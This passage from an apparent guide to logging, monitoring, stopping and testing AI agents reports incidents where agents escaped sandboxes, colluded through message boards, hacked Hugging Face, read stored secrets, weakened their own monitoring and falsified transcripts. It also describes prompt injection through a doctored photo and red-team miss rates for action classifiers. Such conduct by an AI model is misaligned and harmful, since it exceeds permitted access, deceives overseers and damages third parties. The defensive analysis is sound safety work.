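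An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards. To detect this, the shop can copy the latest fingerprint every hour to an account with another company. Changing any entry logged before the last copy would then produce a mismatch. Entries logged since that copy remain exposed, and at 500 requests a day, an average hour adds about 21 requests. The copies also reveal whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

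These links can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded every refund. To check both, the shop needs an independent record, such as the payment service's list of refunds. It can compare its log with that list each night and investigate any refund that appears in only one of them.

### Complete records and privacy

The messages that explained the kettle refund also contain personal data. Customers send their addresses, photographs of their homes and sometimes details of an illness to explain a late return. A complete trace copies this data to a second place, where staff who never deal with customers may be able to read it. Holloran recommends keeping prompts out of traces by default. This protects customers, but it would have prevented the investigator from finding the cause of the mistake.

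The shop can reduce the conflict by storing events and content separately:

| Part | What it holds | Who can read it | How long the shop keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Times, amounts, record numbers, rules and fingerprints | Investigators and auditors | Two years |
| Content store | Messages, photographs, prompts and tool results | An investigator assigned to the case | 60 days |
| Card numbers, passwords and keys | Nothing | Nobody | The harness removes them first |

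The shop accepts damage claims for 30 days after delivery, so 60 days leaves some time for complaints about a refund. If a complaint arrives after the 60 days, the investigator can see what the agent paid and under which rule, but she may not be able to find out why it paid. The event log is still personal data as long as the shop can link customer C-2208 to a name, so it also needs access limits and a deletion date.

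AESIA advises setting the retention period according to the purpose of the records and any laws that apply. Someone has to authorise and document each deletion, and the shop must keep records that are part of a legal case. AESIA also recommends logging who opens the records, when and from where, because staff can misuse stored customer conversations.

It is best to remove secrets before the harness writes the log entry. Microsoft's credential proxy keeps the agent's own login details out of the logs. The shop can filter out other secrets in a collector, a program that receives records from the harness and forwards them to storage. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes this arrangement. The collector still receives the unfiltered text, so it needs protection too. Filters also miss some secrets, which is another reason to delete the content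 early.

Removing secrets from the record can destroy evidence. Suppose several customers' messages contain a fake notice from head office, asking for refunds to the same card. If the filter replaces each card number with "[card]", the investigator can't tell that the card is the same. The filter could instead replace each number with a fingerprint made with a secret key, so that matching cards have matching fingerprints. An ordinary fingerprint would be unsafe because there are few enough possible card numbers for a computer to try them all.

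Removing a customer's message from an entry in a hash-linked log would break the chain. The shop can avoid this by storing messages separately and keeping only a keyed fingerprint of each message in the log, with a different key for each conversation. It can then delete a message and its key, and the chain still matches. While the message exists, the shop can also use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered it.

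### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. It doesn't mention hash-linking or require a full transcript.

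Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it. They must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can override both retention rules, so the Act doesn't authorise a company to keep every conversation indefinitely. Article 19 doesn't contain the ten-year minimum that Bernstein gives for high-risk systems' logs.

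A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the three articles' logging rules unchanged.

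| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. A system already on the market or in use by the date that applies to it is generally exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change.

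A refund agent for an online shop is probably not high-risk, because neither annex lists ordinary customer service. That could change if the shop used the agent's records to decide which clerks to promote, since AESIA gives a promotion system as an example of high-risk AI. The shop could also take on a provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose this way.

Companies that sell general-purpose agents will find it harder to avoid the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. The draft dates from May, and even the final guidelines won't be binding.

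### What a log can miss

Isolating an agent can hide its actions from the company that uses it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their computers to look for suspicious programs. When business customers tried Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't show what the agent was doing. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, which contains the code but also prevents the security software from inspecting it. The software can detect the virtual machine only as a single process.

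Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs through OpenTelemetry's transfer protocol, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If a company collects the logs every 15 minutes and the agent uploads a confidential file in two seconds, the upload may have finished almost 15 minutes before anyone could see the log entry.

A company could install security software inside the virtual machine, but code that took control of the machine could disable that software. Monitoring connections through a network proxy outside the virtual machine is safer. The proxy can report each connection as it happens, but not what the code does between connections. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine partly because they were harder to audit there.

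Even a live, complete log can look normal when an attacker controls the agent. Anthropic warns that once a planted instruction has made an agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Suppose a customer's photograph of an undamaged $40 kettle contains small text telling the photo checker to report a crack, and the agent then refunds the kettle. The refund record has the right customer, a permitted amount, a valid rule and a photo report as evidence, so it looks the same as the record of an honest refund.

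Anthropic goes further and says that no sign of the attack remains afterwards, but that depends on what the log contains. When an attacker got files out of Cowork through Anthropic's own service, a record of the destination would have shown only an approved address, while a record of the receiving account would have shown that it wasn't the user's. Similarly, an investigator could find the hidden text in the kettle photograph, but only if the shop had kept the photograph and she had a reason to open it.

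The shop can make such a search easier by recording who supplied each piece of evidence. The delivery date comes from the shop's own system, while the photo report depends on a file from the customer. After finding one doctored photo, the investigator could list every refund that relied on a customer's file and check those first.

Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. A small, fast model can do the inspection. The shop could scan photographs and messages in the same way and record the result in the trace. If the shop later uses a model to review the traces, it has to treat their contents as untrusted, because the reviewing model could also follow an instruction planted in them.

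## Watching agents at work and stopping them

A complete trace doesn't save the shop any money if nobody reads it until two days after a wrongful refund. A monitor is a person or automated system that reviews agent behaviour during or after a run and raises alerts. Its alerts limit the damage only if they reach someone who can stop the agent in time.

### From trace to response

Suppose fraudsters discover that one photograph of a cracked kettle always gets them a refund, and they start sending it from many accounts. The shop might respond like this:

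1. The harness sends a record of every tool call to the monitor as it happens.
2. The monitor, which is a separate model, notices that six customers have sent the same photograph within an hour.
3. It gives the alert a high severity because the refunds are still going out.
4. The alerting system phones the employee on call.
5. She can't rule out fraud, so she pauses the refund tool.
6. An investigator uses the traces to find every refund that relied on the photograph.
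7. The developer adds a check for repeated photographs, and a manager turns the refund tool back on.

A check that examines one action at a time would approve each of these refunds. The monitor catches the fraud because it can compare runs.

Coverage, the share of runs that reach the monitor, is easy to neglect because a monitor can't raise an alert about a run it never receives. A monitor that detects 90% of the bad runs it receives, but receives only 60% of all runs, catches about 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the bad ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code and missed all calls by subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task. Developers don't currently disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. The shop can check its own coverage by comparing the model calls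 its monitor has reviewed with the calls on its provider's bill.

The shop should also decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert, so that an employee doesn't have to work it out at 3 a.m.

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A reply gives the wrong deadline for returns | A clerk corrects it the next working day |
| Medium | The agent requests a refund after an unclear photo report | The harness passes the conversation to a clerk |
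| High | Several accounts send the same photograph | The system phones the employee on call, who pauses refunds unless she can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Critical | The agent tries to raise its own refund limit | The harness stops all the agent's runs, then the system phones |

Only alerts at the top two levels should wake anyone. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 0.2% of its 500 daily runs, which is one error a day. A monitor that detects 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 1% of good runs would produce about 0.8 true alerts and 5 false ones a day, so only about one alert in seven would be real. An employee who got a phone call for each alert would probably soon give them as little attention as Claude Code's users give permission prompts.

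### Reviewing actions and written reasoning

Ordinary code can do some of the monitoring. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents that use tools, recommends learning how an agent normally uses its tools and raising an alert when it departs from that pattern, for example with a burst of deletions or unusual network traffic. Such checks take little compute, but they would miss a single unjustified refund, so the shop also needs a model that reads the run.

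METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment that tested how well one model can monitor another. Agents attempted an extra task alongside an ordinary one, and a second model reviewed their actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be pursuing something other than the ordinary task. The monitor's accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models, so a developer who upgrades an agent has to check that the old monitor still works.

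Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called the chain of thought, can reveal things that the action doesn't. Suppose the refund agent writes that a photograph is too blurry to show a crack but that a refund will close the ticket. The refund looks normal, and only the reasoning shows that the agent issued it after noting that its evidence was poor.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its action classifier so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. A monitor that sees the agent's reasoning can reduce the same risk by using it only as grounds for suspicion and never to excuse an action that looks wrong.

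Training could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. If training penalizes a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear evidence that this made the reasoning less useful to monitors, although it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The harm may depend on how strong the pressure from grading is and what it targets. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less informative, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning.

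When a monitor finds an agent taking a forbidden shortcut, fixing the tool or task that allowed the shortcut is safer than training the model until the alerts stop. The shop doesn't train models, but it could make a similar mistake with its instructions. If it told the agent never to express doubts about photographs, alerts about blurry ones would stop but the refunds would continue.

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent should therefore not be able to change its monitor's settings.

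### The cost of a delay

An agent that takes 10 actions a minute takes 300 more during a 30-minute delay. In general:

*further actions = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)*

Real agents can keep up a similar pace. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That is an average of about five a minute.

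Short delays add up. An agent could take 600 actions in the hour before it stops if the shop collects its logs every 15 minutes, the monitor takes 5 minutes to review them, and the employee on call needs 10 minutes to reach a computer and 30 minutes to decide.

How much harm those actions do depends on the agent's limits. With a $500 cap on daily refunds, a faulty agent could reach the cap within a few minutes, and a faster response would hardly reduce the loss. Data leaks have no such cap. If one action in ten is a reply that reveals another customer's address, a 30-minute delay exposes 30 more customers. If even one disclosure would be unacceptable, the shop has to block it in advance, because a monitor may detect it only after the agent has sent the message.

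### Stopping and restarting

Ending the agent's process doesn't cancel work it has already queued or passed to other systems. To stop the refund agent properly, the shop would go through these steps:

1. The harness refuses all further tool calls but keeps the agent's state for investigators.
2. The developer revokes the agent's credentials, in case the agent or an attacker has copied them.
3. Staff cancel queued work, such as refunds on overnight hold, unsent replies and tasks that the agent has passed to other agents.
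4. They check every action that had started but not finished, and complete or undo it.
5. Clerks take over the open conversations.

*SoK* recommends similar steps, including cutting off network access, and advises organisations to practise them and record how long containment takes. It also describes milder responses. For example, the harness could require a person to approve each action, or let the agent continue in a simulation where its actions have no effect.

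The fourth step matters because an abrupt stop can cause damage. If the harness stops the agent after it reserves a replacement kettle but before it creates the order, the kettle can't be sold until somebody releases it. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database might leave both copies incomplete. The developer should decide in advance which operations must finish before a stop takes effect.

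An agent also needs a way to stop itself. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a test in January in which Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abort when it could no longer complete the task, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model then broke into another organisation's machine and continued until it had used up its token budget. The model was responsible for the break-in, but a working abort command might have prevented it. The shop's agent should always be able to hand a conversation to a clerk.

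More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it. A mistaken half-hour pause would send about ten requests to clerks, at a cost of around $50, so the shop can let any employee pause the agent without asking. Only a named manager should restart it, because a mistaken restart could repeat the incident. The manager first needs to know what went wrong, whether the fix works and whether the agent left anything behind.

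### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. It was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet, mostly to cheat on the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main part of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files on it. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

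OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report it published the same day describe the warning signs.

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
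| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of a server that the agents had overloaded | OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

Staff noticed the unintended internet access almost immediately after it began on May 26. In June they also correctly identified the source of the alert. In both cases the company detected the problem but didn't stop the agents.

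The July restart failed because OpenAI had fixed only part of the problem. It closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, and rebuilding the server incidentally wiped the message board. Staff who responded to the June alert had already identified the board, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know about it or understand its importance. Agents were back on the internet soon after midnight on July 8, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

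The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI already ran monitors that read agents' reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

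The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, and starting sooner could have prevented the agents from reading the secrets.

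On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Agents running a different model had already found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on July 29.

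Impossible tasks contributed to the agents' behaviour. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

### OpenAI's new rules and its claim about them

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The monitors notify security and research staff, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.

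OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. It is still deciding who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

The 30 minutes for a decision don't include the time needed to detect the problem and send the alert. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, so the alert and the decision together could take an hour. An agent that takes five actions a minute could take 300 more in that time.

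OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach and many wrote openly about what they were doing. One that declined to join in described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking". OpenAI also ran Auto-review, which it already used in its products, on some of the transcripts and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

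However, OpenAI already knew what to look for. During its investigation, it improved its monitor's recall, the share of bad behaviour it detects, for the types of behaviour in this incident. It doesn't say how many of those improvements it has deployed. If it has deployed them, the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of incident. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate, and a monitor that paged staff about every persistent agent would have caught this attack too. METR didn't check the claim because its investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own report.

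A fairer test would run the pre-incident monitor on these transcripts mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. OpenAI could then report how early the monitor would have first paged staff correctly and how many false pages it would have sent.

Even paging staff early might not have stopped the attack, since the June alert didn't, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the better monitor. In June, staff had to decide whether the run was dangerous enough to stop. The new rule would have required them to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, which it was not. This assumes that OpenAI would have rated the alert as severe under criteria it is still developing.

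### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's. Two companies anonymously supplied one each. METR grades each case by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

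No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. This is a good reason to improve monitoring coverage, and the later failure at OpenAI is consistent with METR's conclusion.

The conclusion is weaker evidence about incidents in general. The catalogue includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it favours agents that left evidence. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, so the catalogue is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

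METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. They could redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it.

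The stored evidence may already be less reliable than it was when METR compiled the catalogue. In July, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the test's scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Agents could make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run.

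OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding, because an intact log can still record a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI also found that the agents wrote very openly about these attempts in their reasoning, which is another reason to keep the reasoning informative. But the shop shouldn't depend on that openness, so it still needs the nightly comparison with the payment service's list of refunds.

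Searching old transcripts does not replace a working monitor. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised internet access and found three cases. The AI agent it used for the search missed some transcripts, including the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't abort its task. Anthropic found that case in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

### Telling people outside the company

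People whose systems an agent has affected may need to know before the developer finishes investigating. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected the breach to its agents, and published the news the next day. It was much less open about what its agents had done on other websites.

One of these was DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents used it to leave messages for one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings in September. The activity went back to mid-May. These agents had permission to use the web, so they didn't have to escape from a sandbox.

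OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already described. It acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, especially when an incident doesn't look like a conventional security breach. A few days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that outside researchers had again found more affected sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

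According to Nolan, agents also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers said the agents had got around restrictions on automated access but hadn't hacked a private database. The owners of the keys still needed a prompt warning so they could replace the keys.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports of cases from the previous six months. It is also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That might help with failures like the one in May, when one team saw the problem but the people responsible for incidents didn't know about it.

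*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviewed leading developers' public safety policies and found that about half described a dedicated system for responding to incidents. Some of the other developers may have one that they haven't published.

Under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to authorities, not the public. Thousands of agents' messages on an abandoned wiki don't clearly fit either category. The rules may also not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could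 have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers' reports on internal use include any attempt at an unauthorised action, even if it did no serious harm, because the aim is to spot warning signs. Under that standard, OpenAI would have reported the wiki. Such a low threshold produces many minor reports, so it suits a regular summary for a regulator better than an urgent public notice. People whose systems or data an agent has reached need a separate and much faster warning.

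*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes what a developer should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators to request. The tools an agent used and its written reasoning can both help explain an incident. If the shop's agent sent one customer's address to another, the shop should tell the affected customer which details it disclosed and when. The full trace, which contains other people's data, should go only to the investigator.

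## Testing whether the safeguards work

A safeguard can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because on most days it has nothing to stop. For example, OpenAI's network filter didn't cover DNS, and an agent eventually used DNS to get past it. The shop should trigger each safeguard on purpose and record what happens.

### A test for each safeguard

A boundary test attempts something just outside a limit. Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of the system. A replay runs recorded requests through new rules, and in red-teaming, people play the attacker. In drills, staff practice their response, and measurement in use checks real runs after the agent goes live.

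| Safeguard | Test | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and egress control | Boundary test: a script in the microVM tries to open another customer's files and contact an outside server | Every attempt fails, and the server receives nothing |
| $50 refund cap | Boundary test: a script requests refunds of $50.00 and $50.01 | The payment service pays only the first |
| $500 daily cap | Boundary test: with the total at $460, ten conversations request $40 refunds at once | The payment service pays one |
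| Idempotency keys | Injected fault: the harness loses the confirmation of a refund | The payment service lists one refund |
| Approval rules | Injected fault: the delivery-date look-up fails | The refund waits for a clerk |
| A new version of the rules | Replay: last month's refund requests | A manager agrees with a sample of the changed decisions |
| Reply classifier and message scan | Red-teaming: outsiders write attacks that the developer never sees | Few attacks succeed, and harmless messages still get through |
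| Backups | Drill: staff repair a copy of the order database with 40 scrambled orders | The 40 orders are right, and later orders survive |
| Monitor and on-call employee | Drill: someone sends a fake burst of fraud through a copy of the system at night | The employee pauses refunds within the target time |
| All of them together | Measurement in use: a clerk checks a random sample of finished runs | The error rate stays below the shop's limit |

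A script, not the agent, should run the boundary tests, because the agent might pass by never trying to cross the boundary. The developer should then switch off each safeguard in a copy of the system and rerun its test. If the $50.01 refund still fails without the cap, something else is blocking it, perhaps an empty test account, and the first test didn't show that the cap works.

*CodeIPI*, a prompt-injection test for coding agents, plants fake secrets called canaries in a container with no network connection, so a leak does no harm. If a canary turns up in the agent's output, the agent would have leaked a real secret in the same place. The test has 35 tasks with planted instructions and 10 harmless ones, and no model mistook a harmless task for an attack. However, a model that wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless tasks would still get all 10 right about once in 18 tries (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6%).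 The shop needs many more than 10 harmless messages to learn how often its own scan blocks honest customers.

Injected faults should cover more than lost connections. One of the five questions Microsoft uses to review its agent platform is whether an operation reliably stops running unattended when its evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous. The shop can test all three cases by making the look-up time out, return yesterday's refund history, or return two orders that both contain a kettle. In each case the refund should go to a clerk.

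Replays take little work because nobody has to run the agent again. If the shop wants a clerk to review requests from any customer who has had an earlier refund, it can apply the new rule to last month's 9,000 refund requests and count how many more would go to a clerk. If there are 1,800, the clerks will see 60 more a day, and the shop may prefer a narrower rule. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block, so a rule that passes still needs a live test.

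Near misses make good test cases. A developer can save them and replay them to check whether each new version of a classifier still blocks them. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. To find gaps in a collection of cases, a developer can label each run by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in a benchmark of recorded agent runs. The developer might find that the collection has forty attacks hidden in messages and none hidden in photographs.

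### Other routes to the same effect

Microsoft also asks whether the agent can achieve the same effect through another tool or route that avoids the control. Microsoft had to close such a gap in its own platform, and auto mode had one when the agent edited a file instead of running a command.

The shop could test its refund tool perfectly and still lose money in other ways:

- The agent marks an order as cancelled, and the shop's software automatically refunds it.
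- The agent lowers the price of a paid order, and the payment service returns the difference.
- A customer wants $90 back for a coffee machine, and the agent pays $45 twice, once for the machine and once for its free filter.
- The agent sends a replacement toaster worth $60 because a $60 refund needs approval.
- The agent puts a $200 voucher code in its reply.

The developer can find these routes by working backwards from the effect. Every loss of this kind ends in a payment, a parcel or a voucher. The developer lists every program that can create each of these, then checks whether the agent can trigger that program and which limit applies. A cap on the payment account covers every route that ends in a payment, including routes nobody has thought of, but it does not limit parcels.

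The developer can also run a capable model in a copy of the shop and ask it to get money out. Models can be good at this. Anthropic reports that during outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Such a test needs safeguards of its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described a challenge that was impossible because it was misconfigured. A model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's own testing systems. In another of the institute's tests, agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Before resuming them, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for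 evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The shop's copy should contain invented customers and have no connection to the live payment account.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Developers tend to test for the failures they already have in mind, so Anthropic had two outside companies attack auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier approves or blocks actions.

The first was Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which ran a two-week pilot. It inserted invented attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the classifier. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a set of attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

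The held-out result is more useful, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks it had been given. On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 in every 100, the new one would miss about 6 of those and about 2 of the other 88, or roughly 8 in all. The improvement seems to carry over to new attacks, but it also came with some new failures, so the shop should rerun its old tests after every fix.

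Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate does not carry over to real work, because Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the new version, which may catch more attacks partly because it blocks more actions overall, including harmless ones.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) draws practical lessons from the pilot, including one about when a classifier should step in. It can do so when the agent writes something risky, which may block harmless drafts, or when the agent runs or publishes it, which leaves fewer chances to catch it. The shop has the same choice with refunds and can safely wait, since a refund does no damage until the harness sends the request. Apollo plans to repeat such tests when new monitors come out or when models become riskier.

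The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. It wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times against each model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or a data leak. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

This is a good result for the whole system, but it is weak evidence about auto mode, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode or any other added safeguard. That rate matches 2 successes in 2,160 attempts on three models, so auto mode could have stopped at most two more attacks. The results for OpenAI's Codex better show what a reviewer adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks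 that would otherwise have worked.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and, unlike a real attacker, didn't adapt them to the models in the test. In August, Willison (2026) wrote about an outside researcher who had found a way past auto mode that reportedly worked most of the time. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% when researchers prepared the attacks better.

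### What a small sample can show

Anthropic's most realistic test of auto mode used 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about 9. In another sample of 52, it might miss 6 or 13 by chance alone. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic would need around 220 real actions to narrow the interval to about 5 percentage points on either side. These are hard to collect because each requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to notice. Invented actions are easy to produce in large numbers, but even a precise miss rate measured on them may not hold for real ones. For example, Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks, which doesn't imply that it would miss the same share of real overeager actions.

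A test with no failures also leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which is close to a simple fraction:

*upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent attempts*

For 720 attempts, the limit is 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But these attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If Claude ignores a fake invoice once, it will probably ignore the same invoice the next nine times. If all ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would be 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%. The right figure lies between the two. Testing 720 different scenarios once each would have avoided this problem. Both limits assume that future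 attacks resemble the 72 scenarios.

The shop can use the same formula to plan its checks. To show with 95% confidence that costly errors occur in fewer than 0.2% of runs, a clerk would have to check 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 randomly chosen runs and find no such error. At three minutes each, that would take 75 hours. If the clerk found even one such error, they would have to check more runs.

Repeating a scenario is still worthwhile, for a different reason. Attackers can keep trying until they get lucky. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, as Anthropic reports, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% on one attempt to between 5% and 6% over 100 adaptive ones. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success would be

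*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰*

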